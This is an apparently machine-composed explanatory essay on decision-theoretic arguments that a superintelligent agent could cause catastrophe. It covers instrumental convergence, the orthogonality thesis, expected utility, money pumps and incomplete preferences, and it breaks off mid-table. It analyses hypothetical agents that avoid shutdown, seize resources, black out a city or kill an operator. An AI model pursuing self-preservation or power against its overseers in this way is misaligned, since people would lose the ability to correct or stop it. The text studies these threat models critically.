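# Decision-theoretic arguments that a superintelligent agent could cause catastrophic harm

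## What is the argument, and which ideas from decision theory does it use?

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Since 2008, several writers on artificial intelligence have used it to argue that a superintelligent agent could do catastrophic harm without wishing anyone ill. They use "superintelligent agent" to mean, roughly, a system that pursues goals and is far better than people at choosing effective ways to achieve them.

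The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives one of the argument's standard examples, an agent that values only calculating the decimals of pi. The goal is harmless in itself, but calculation needs computers, and computers need matter and energy, so an agent that controls more of both can calculate more decimals. People occupy land and use electricity that could serve the calculation. They might also switch the machine off, which would end the calculation. For such an agent, Bostrom wrote, human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". The agent may cooperate with people for years because cooperation is the best way to get decimals, but it has no reason to continue if it comes to expect more decimals from a world without people.

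### Lotteries, utilities and goals

Defenders and critics of the argument use the same terms to describe such an agent. A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, and the numbers represent how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, the *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

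EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An *expected utility maximiser* always picks an available option with the highest expected utility.

Utilities represent an agent's choices, not amounts of pleasure, so an agent can have them without having feelings. If an agent assigns utilities of 0, 60 and 100 to three outcomes, it is indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. The scale is a convention. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) scales all utilities from 0 to 1 in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which doesn't change the agent's choices.

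Suppose the pi agent has two plans for the coming year. It can run only on its own data centre, or it can also divert the electricity supply of a nearby city. Diverting the supply would black out the city even if the operators then stopped the calculation. The agent's utility function gives one unit of utility for every trillion decimals it calculates.

| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
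| Own data centre | 100 trillion decimals, city has power | 0.9 | 100 |
| Own data centre | Hardware fails: no decimals, city has power | 0.1 | 0 |
| Divert the city's supply | 150 trillion decimals, blackout | 0.7 | 150 |
| Divert the city's supply | Operators step in: no decimals, blackout | 0.3 | 0 |

The first plan has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the second has 0.7 × 150 = 105, so the agent diverts the supply. It may predict the blackout perfectly well, but its utility function leaves the blackout out, which has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

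If the designers subtract 20 units for a blackout, the expected value of the second plan falls to 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × (−20) = 85. This is below the first plan's 90, so the agent leaves the city alone. Any penalty above 15 has this effect if the operators have a 30% chance of stopping the agent. But a penalty that restrains a weaker agent can be too small for a stronger one with the same goal. An agent capable enough to rule out intervention would expect 150 − 20 = 130 from the second plan, and the designers would need a penalty of more than 60 to deter it.

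The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described the same omission in a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning games against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so if it expects its engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the engineer, and nothing in its utility function "gives a negative weight to murder".

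A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake, and the utility function represents it directly. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent pursues because it helps with its final goals, and it need not appear in the utility function. Suppose that under the first plan, the pi agent could install spare servers, which would reduce its output by 2 trillion decimals but raise its chance of success from 90% to 99%. Expected utility would rise from 90 to 0.99 × 98, or about 97, so the agent will install the servers even though its utility function has no term for them. The arithmetic would be the same if the 10% risk came from operators who might switch the machine off, and the agent put the effort into preventing them from doing so. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, compares this with air travel. Passengers buy plane tickets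 because they want to get somewhere, and there is no need to suppose they have a separate urge to buy tickets.

### Where the argument came from

The worry predates its decision-theoretic form. In their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, with suggesting that a program for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers. Bostrom introduced a similar agent, the paperclip maximiser, in 2003.

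Five years later, Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made a general argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He listed drives to self-improvement, to clear goals and economically rational behaviour, to protecting the utility function from change, to self-protection, and to acquiring resources and using them efficiently. In his talk presenting the paper, transcribed in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, he said that even a chess robot would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers took great care. He based his claim about such different systems on a theorem from economics. As he read it, an agent must behave as if it maximised expected utility, or else others can exploit it and it loses resources for nothing.

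Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote the best-known sentence on the subject in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that an AI need neither hate nor love you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something ...".

Bostrom's 2012 paper gave the argument the form that philosophers now discuss. He separated two claims that Omohundro had not distinguished. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Bostrom named five of these: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people feel no such urge to file a tax return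 even though filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies.

Bostrom argued in a footnote that even an agent with a modest final goal can want far more resources than the goal seems to require. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recount them, since every recount slightly raises the probability that there really are 32. Each recount helps much less than the one before. Bostrom's claim holds only if acquiring the extra resources has no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility.

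Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) says that one can begin to see the outlines of an argument for fearing that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". The quoted phrase has attracted the most criticism, and J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points out that Bostrom introduced it with this qualification. Yudkowsky has been far less guarded, and wrote in 2023 that the most likely result of building such a system under present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

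Later lists from this side of the debate are longer. Arbital adds learning about the world and ensuring that intelligences with similar goals exist in the future, and it treats survival as a special case of the second. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *Instrumental Convergence*, on the If Anyone Builds It site that supplements their 2025 book, adds preventing rival superintelligences and preferring plans that are fast, reliable and leave few decisions to anyone else. They attribute the danger to indifference, as Bostrom had.

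### The argument in steps

Most items on these lists are forms of power or contribute to it, where *power* means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Using this term makes the argument short enough to state as numbered steps.

1. A sufficiently capable agent will act as an expected utility maximiser.
2. Its final goals may differ from the goals that people want it to have.
3. For most final goals, gaining power and avoiding shutdown raise expected utility.
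4. An agent of this kind that is able to take control from people will do so.
5. Building such an agent therefore carries a risk of *disempowerment*: people's lasting loss of control over their collective future.

Decision theory contributes most to the first and third steps. The first is a claim about how an agent chooses means. It leaves the agent's ends open, since a maximiser can rank outcomes in any way. Tarsney adopts this claim as a working assumption, but calls it substantive and doubts the usual arguments for it.

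The second step is about *misalignment*, a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its designers or users want it to pursue. The orthogonality thesis, which some philosophers dispute, can't establish this step alone because it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. A developer could accept it and still build a system with good goals. Tarsney therefore adds a practical premise, that developers will find it hard to give an agent the values they intend, or at least hard to be confident before deployment that they have succeeded. This premise is about engineering, and no theorem about rational choice is relevant to it.

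"Most final goals", in the third step, is hard to define because there are infinitely many possible goals, and "most" requires some way of counting them. Arbital's rough method is to take all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable utility functions, and call a strategy convergent if it seems useful for at least 90% of them. The entry acknowledges that the 90% threshold is arbitrary. Nobody is expected to do the count, so whether a strategy qualifies is a judgement about what the result would be. Tarsney and Gallow instead imagine drawing a utility function at random, which lets them calculate results. One objection is that developers do not draw goals at random. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) make a version of this objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. They argue that what matters is whether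 power serves the goals future systems will actually have, which may or may not be typical of goals in general.

The fourth step combines several claims. Tarsney distinguishes three ways in which an agent's pursuit of power could end in catastrophe. If the agent succeeds, people might lose control, which would itself be a catastrophe. It might use its power for a final goal that is ruinous for people, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or the best way to get and keep power might involve killing or enslaving people. All three assume that the agent can overcome resistance, and Bales and colleagues give three reasons to think AI systems might be able to: their superior ability, large numbers of cheap copies, and people's willingness to give them control of useful work.

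The same review gives several reasons why someone might deploy a system that posed such a risk: they may not believe in the danger, companies or governments may be competing with each other, or the system may appear safe during development and become dangerous afterwards. The numbered argument doesn't address why anyone would deploy such a system, but Joe Carlsmith's six-premise version does. Carlsmith's version is the main target of David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

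### Useful to have, rational to pursue

The third step contains an ambiguity that goes back to Bostrom's definition of convergent instrumental values. He defined them as values whose attainment would improve the agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and added that this implies they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This moves from a claim about what would be useful for an agent to have to a claim about what it will pursue.

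Gallow uses an example to show that an agent won't necessarily be likely to pursue something just because having it would serve the agent's ends. A billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Suppose a person's present life has a value of 60, the same life with a billion dollars received as a gift has a value of 100, and a life spent successfully earning the billion has a value of 50. Receiving the money would raise the value of the person's life by 40, but pursuing it would lower that value by 10 even if success were certain, and any chance of failure would make pursuing it worse still. Gallow's example for machines is an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. More resources might be useful, but acquiring them would delay the delivery.

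There is a second gap between the two claims. Arbital, which is otherwise sympathetic to the argument, warns that showing a strategy to be better than doing nothing says very little about whether an agent would choose it. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco might be better than not going, but a $400 ticket would also get you there. To show that agents will seek power, one has to compare seeking it with their best alternative.

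A natural reply is that a superintelligent agent could gain power with few drawbacks. Bostrom's own case relies on this. He expected mature technology to make resources far easier to acquire, and he allowed that agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find acquiring them worthwhile. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small has already assumed something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. He is partly right, because what an agent gives up by its own lights depends on its goals. But the probability of failure depends on its abilities, and so does much of the time and material a plan uses. In the example of the city's electricity, greater ability removed the 30% chance of failure without changing what the agent valued. Greater capability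 therefore brings useful power closer to being worth pursuing, by an amount that varies with the goal.

Thorstad adds a third claim, stronger than both of Bostrom's: that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people pursue some money, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Even fewer want to rule the world. The fourth step of the argument depends on this third claim. In the earlier calculation, it requires agents whose penalty for harming people is missing or too small to outweigh what they could gain. The pi agent is such an agent by construction, because the loss of humanity would not reduce anything in its utility function.

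## Could a superintelligent agent have any goal at all?

The pi agent is extremely good at choosing means to a goal that most people would find pointless. According to the orthogonality thesis, this combination of intelligence and goal is possible. Many people suspect that it isn't, because anything so intelligent would realise that there are better things to do. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

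Bostrom's thesis covers "more or less any final goal", and the qualification allows for exceptions. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but concedes at the start that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe couldn't function. Armstrong therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, but these exclusions don't rule out a goal such as calculating the decimals of pi.

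### Possible, buildable, likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The first is that, for almost any goal, there could be a highly intelligent agent that has it. The second is that if people can build a superintelligent agent at all, they can build one with almost any goal. The third is that the agents people actually build have a substantial chance of ending up with goals nobody wanted. Bostrom's thesis is only the first of these, and he adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be hard in practice.

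In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky gives a simple argument that a superintelligent agent could have any goal. He imagines aliens who credibly offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do the same planning without the payment. Yudkowsky also defends a stronger version of the thesis, that such an agent need not be more complicated or less efficient than its task requires. This version would be false if, for example, an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot that also made it a worse planner.

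According to Armstrong, a sceptic would have to accept that there is some goal that no society could build into an efficient agent, even if it were highly motivated and had a million years and huge resources. The sceptic would also have to accept that no pattern of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some behaviour, could produce an efficient agent with that goal. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that developers can already train systems to excel at almost any reward function, including one as simple as a video game score. Dung leaves open whether this also holds for systems with the wide real-world competence of a superintelligent agent.

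Neither argument shows much about which goals are likely. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that even if everything on Armstrong's list is false, superintelligent agents could still have very similar goals, as humans do.

The risk argument requires only a mild form of the likelihood claim. The argument's second step is that an agent's final goals *may* differ from the ones people want it to have, and a 10% chance of that would be enough to worry about. The possibility of bad goals matters because it means people can't rely on intelligence alone to guarantee good ones.

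### Can knowledge supply a goal?

Defenders of the thesis often draw on David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining leads you to take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. On this view, reason helps an agent choose how to pursue its final goals but doesn't set them. A more intelligent agent would therefore have more true beliefs and better plans, but it wouldn't acquire a new final goal just by learning more.

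Bostrom says the thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or its design might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs and desires.

Moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, are natural opponents of the view that a superintelligent agent could have any goal, if they also think that knowing these truths motivates an agent to act on them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) lists three claims these opponents need: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them is compelled to act on them.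 He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Parts of this argument are popular with specialists in metaethics. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate, and 45% favoured its denial. The survey doesn't show how many hold both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligent agent might be neither.

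Dung argues that even the strongest internalism wouldn't rule out a dangerous superintelligent agent. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but is completely unmoved by it. Strong internalists would say that the professor isn't sincerely making moral judgements, not that such a person is impossible. They would have to say the same about a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

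The realist can reply that the machine would then lack moral knowledge, and that a truly superintelligent agent would lack no knowledge. Yudkowsky's persuasive answer to this kind of argument is that an agent that can predict exactly what people will say and think about morality, and can build whatever it wants, is dangerous whether or not we call it intelligent. To rule out such an agent, the realist has to show that an agent unmoved by morality would be worse at prediction or planning. The philosopher Peter Railton comes closest to this. Dung reports that Railton suggests learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. This would make an amoral superintelligent agent less likely, but Railton doesn't claim that it would be impossible.

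### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different complaint. They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People who defend the first premise mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. Bostrom's book, for instance, defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the meaning changes, the conclusion that AI poses an existential risk doesn't follow.

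Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. Something that far exceeds human abilities should also be able to revise its goals.

Suppose instead that the intelligence in question is instrumental. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go far better than any person, has a lot of instrumental intelligence within its games, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider things outside the game and work out, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to take a wider view as part of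 general intelligence. They ask why a system that can work this out could not also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They conclude that the standard argument fails, though they accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, but it would need some standard for deciding whether another goal was better, and the standard it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser will keep its goal if it expects a million paperclips from doing so and a thousand from switching to preserving ecosystems. Häggström allows for unusual cases. The maximiser would switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and offered to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips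 if it agreed, because switching would then lead to more paperclips.

He also finds two meanings in the claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to the Go program. The program can consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the statement is false when killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, and a very intelligent program won't believe it. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the program can see that the statement is true and still have no reason to care.

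This answers the objection that the line between the two kinds of thought is arbitrary. Müller and Cannon describe an adult who lets a child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. A chess program that considered enough beyond the game could work out that losing would please the child, and even that ethicists would approve. The adult acts on that thought because they care about the child. An agent may be able to reason about ethics, but whether it acts on its conclusions depends on what it already wants.

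Häggström's reply is weakest in assuming that the agent has a stable final goal that governs its reflection. He admits to some circularity, since the Moral Realism Tall Order, if true, would rule out such stability. He also doubts whether people have final goals. If they don't, a trained AI system might not either, and his reply would then apply only to some agents. Rhyss, Ward and Semler (2025) add in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. An expected utility maximiser would still choose to keep its goal in the paperclip example, because it compares the options by its utility function at the time of choosing, but the goals of another kind of agent might drift.

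But goals that drift do not necessarily improve. Bales and colleagues point out that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without the moral self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect. Häggström adds that giving the Tall Order some chance of being true lowers the estimated risk but does not eliminate it. Someone who gives it a 20% chance, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should lower that estimate to 0.8 × 10% = 8%. This calculation assumes that objective morality would protect people. Bostrom has considered the possibility that it would instead require converting nearly all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

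### What does it take to promote a goal?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Nathaniel Sharadin accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent could have any goal. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it *promotes* one of its goals. Bostrom's argument therefore needs the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither of the main accounts of promotion supports this claim.

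On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable than some baseline. Sharadin uses an example to show why the probability just before the action fails as that baseline. An academic who wants tenure has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, a 10% chance of publishing sporadically and a 2% chance of not publishing. Her chance of tenure is 95% if she publishes regularly, 75% if she publishes sporadically and 0.1% if she doesn't publish.

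0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

Publishing sporadically would lower the chance of tenure from 91% to 75%, so by this baseline it works against tenure, even though it is far better than publishing nothing. Sharadin's remedy is to compare actions in pairs, so that publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure when compared with not publishing at all, but not when compared with publishing regularly.

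Sharadin divides Bostrom's claim into two comparisons in the same way. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none does promote almost any goal, but this is alarming only if the agent has no other option. It would be alarming if acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones also promoted almost any goal, but for many goals it doesn't. A million dollars is no more useful than one dollar for buying a stick of gum. Sharadin accepts that extreme resources would be useful to have for an open-ended goal such as calculating pi but, like Gallow, argues that this doesn't show that they are worth pursuing.

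On the other account, an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it more closely. Having an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which you have the gum, so acquiring resources doesn't promote a goal unless the goal itself involves them. This account is a poor guide to behaviour, since it also implies that people have no reason to save up for things they want. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with the probability account.

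Comparing actions in pairs is an improvement, but an expected utility maximiser already compares every option with its best alternative. The pi agent made this comparison before it diverted the city's electricity, and taking more had the higher expected utility. Sharadin's argument shows that we can't draw a conclusion about nearly all agents if we know nothing about their goals, but it doesn't rule out agents like this one. As Sharadin says, Bostrom would need to show that a large enough share of superintelligent agents will have open-ended goals.

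### From any goal to a random goal

The orthogonality thesis doesn't justify treating an agent's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. If one possible goal in a million were safe for people, a random draw would produce an unsafe goal 99.9999% of the time. But the share of possible goals that are safe doesn't determine how likely an agent is to have a safe one. For example, a six-digit lock has a million possible combinations, but its owner opens it almost every time because they know the right one.

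*A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* suggests that the word "orthogonality" may encourage the mistake, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In one small poll, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility instead. The post also quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason to think so.

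Developers train language models on text written by people and then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Both steps favour some goals over others, and the developers are trying to favour goals that people find acceptable. Armstrong himself expected training to focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals", and took the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that making a system intelligent won't by itself give it such goals. The formal results about randomly drawn goals therefore apply to real systems only to the extent that their goals after training resemble a random draw.

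Some critics think that intelligence itself limits which goals an agent can have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence comes with values built in, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is good evidence about evolved minds but weaker evidence about machines trained in other ways. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum post, grants that a paperclip maximiser is possible but argues that it would tend to lose to rivals that value intelligence for its own sake. Its author doesn't expect the winners to care about people, so even a strong link between intelligence and goals might not make AI safer.

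None of this refutes the thesis, because the pi agent is still possible even if training would rarely produce one. A narrower range of goals is not necessarily safe, either. Armstrong's survey of human motivations includes religious saints and serial killers, and people have written about the aims of both. Bales and colleagues ask those who still think that future systems' goals will be essentially arbitrary to explain their reasons more clearly.

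## Would a highly capable agent maximise expected utility?

The pi agent maximises expected utility by stipulation. The first step of the risk argument is the prediction that any sufficiently capable agent will also do so, whatever it wants. People who accept this prediction usually start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and then argue that capable agents will meet its conditions. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about the conditions and about how much we would learn from knowing that an agent met them.

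### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries. It has four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness.* For any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Continuity.* Suppose the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Then it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if the chance of X is high enough, though short of certainty. It will keep Y if the chance of X is low enough, though above zero.
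- *Independence.* If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the standard statement. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. An agent that breaks any of the axioms has no such function.

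The utilities come from the agent's preferences between gambles. The best possible outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee that the agent likes some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as much, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. If the utility is 0.6, independence lets us replace the outcome in any lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. A 50% chance of the middle outcome, and otherwise the worst, then becomes a 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% chance of the best, so the agent prefers it to a 25% chance of the best. Replacing every outcome this way reduces a lottery to a single probability of getting the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

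The theorem describes only agents that satisfy the axioms. We need a further argument to show that a capable agent must satisfy them, or that an agent that violates them would lose money or be outwitted by a rival.

### Paying to go in circles

The usual further argument is the *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, gives a simple example. You prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and you start with C. A trader lets you swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, charging a penny each time. You agree to each swap because you prefer what you are getting, and you end up with C again, three pence poorer. If you started with £3, you would have no money left after 100 rounds.

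No utility function fits these preferences, since A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* using the example of someone who wastes time on taxi rides because they always prefer to be in another city. He stresses that the argument doesn't determine which city anyone should prefer. Similarly, any of the six possible rankings of three pizza toppings would stop a person from paying for a series of swaps that returns them to the topping they started with.

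Yudkowsky presents this as one example from "a large family of coherence theorems". His essay and Omohundro's earlier work are the main sources of what people now call the *coherence argument*. An agent that doesn't act as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a *dominated strategy*, a plan that is worse by its own preferences than another available plan. Designers, training and competition put pressure on an agent to stop wasting what it values, so a sufficiently capable agent will avoid such losses and therefore act as a maximiser. Levine gives a cautious version, in which competition "may" select for agents that we can usefully model as maximising something, even if nobody designed them to.

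The pump with three pennies exploits an agent who never looks ahead, but an agent who does can avoid it. Suppose you know about all three offers, and know that refusing one ends the trading. If you reached the third offer, you would be holding A and would pay to get C. So at the second offer, you are choosing between keeping B and ending up with C. You prefer B, so you stop there, having paid one penny for something you like better than what you started with. The trader hasn't pumped you, even though your preferences are still cyclic. Decision theorists have answered with more elaborate pumps that work even on agents who know every offer in advance. The most thorough collection is in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who argues for each of the four axioms.

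### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. Neither does Leonard Savage's theorem, which writers on AI also cite. It differs mainly in deriving the agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they require only that an agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and don't constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it connects undominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

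Thornley thinks capable agents might well violate the completeness axiom. An agent can choose between two options without preferring either, and it can lack a preference in two ways. You are indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills, and adding a bill to either pot would make you prefer it. You may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't give you one. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Completeness rules out such gaps, and an agent that has one can't be an expected utility maximiser. An expected utility maximiser lacks a preference only between options with equal utility, so the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. But you prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, so those two can't have equal utility.

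There is also a money pump for preferential gaps. An agent that has the egg and a dollar can trade them for the album, and then trade the album for the egg alone. It has no preference against either trade, so it may make both. It would then have lost the dollar, which it could have kept by doing nothing.

Unlike in the earlier pump, the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't require it. The agent can avoid the loss by following a policy of never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up A-plus, it refuses A and keeps the album. This is consistent with its preferences, because it never preferred A to B.

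Thornley shows that, even in a longer series of trades, the policy never forces the agent to choose something it likes less, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up X and then faces a choice between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y, because Y is worse than X, and so requires Z. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, X would be better than Z as well, so both remaining options would be worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have kept X.

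Gustafsson would reply that such a policy is irrational. He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options still ahead. An agent following Thornley's policy violates this principle, because whether it will swap the album for the plain egg depends on whether it once held the egg with the dollar, although its options are the same in either case. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that the principle is open to doubt because such a policy is available. They add that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences, only preferences that could be extended to complete ones without contradiction.

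The risk argument predicts what machines will do, so it doesn't depend on who is right about rationality. Its premise is that pressure will remove machines' avoidable losses. But a machine that keeps a record of what it has turned down avoids this loss while keeping its preference gaps, so the pressure wouldn't remove those gaps. The objection also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them all assume completeness.

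Adam Bales, who co-wrote the 2024 review of arguments for catastrophic risk, points out that continuity has a separate problem, because nobody has found a true money pump for it. An agent might refuse to accept any risk of some terrible outcome. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. This may be odd, but the agent gets what it pays for each time and never suffers a guaranteed loss. Bales suggests that modellers could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption without claiming that the threat of exploitation would force agents to satisfy it.

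### How far does the rescue go?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalised Thornley's idea. Petersen calls an agent *invulnerable* if it is safe from both the pumps its preferences force on it and those they merely permit. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it at the moment of choice and picks any that no other such plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree is invulnerable, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The result holds for any finite tree, not only for examples with two trades.

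A subtler worry is that the gaps in the agent's preferences will close as it makes choices. After giving up the egg with the dollar, it reliably keeps the album when offered the plain egg, as if it preferred the album. Over many choices, its behaviour might become indistinguishable from a maximiser's. Petersen and Eric Chen answer that we shouldn't confuse what an agent does with what its preferences would have allowed. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water will walk to one of them. Halfway there, we can predict where it will end up, but it still had no preference when it set out. No gaps close if the agent never meets options it hadn't known about, and Petersen proves a limit on how many can close if it does.

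A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argued that its proposal only "frontloads" the problem, because the gaps in the agent's preferences all close at once when it picks its plan. I think this objection is fair as a point about prediction.

Once an agent has settled on a plan for every contingency it can foresee, an observer could describe its later behaviour with a complete ranking. But the agent's capability doesn't determine which ranking, and another agent with the same preferences could have settled on a different plan.

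In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that gaps in a system's preferences do leave it worse off, and that a capable system would therefore fill them. They treat a system with gaps as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for one with a different topping. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping.

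| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
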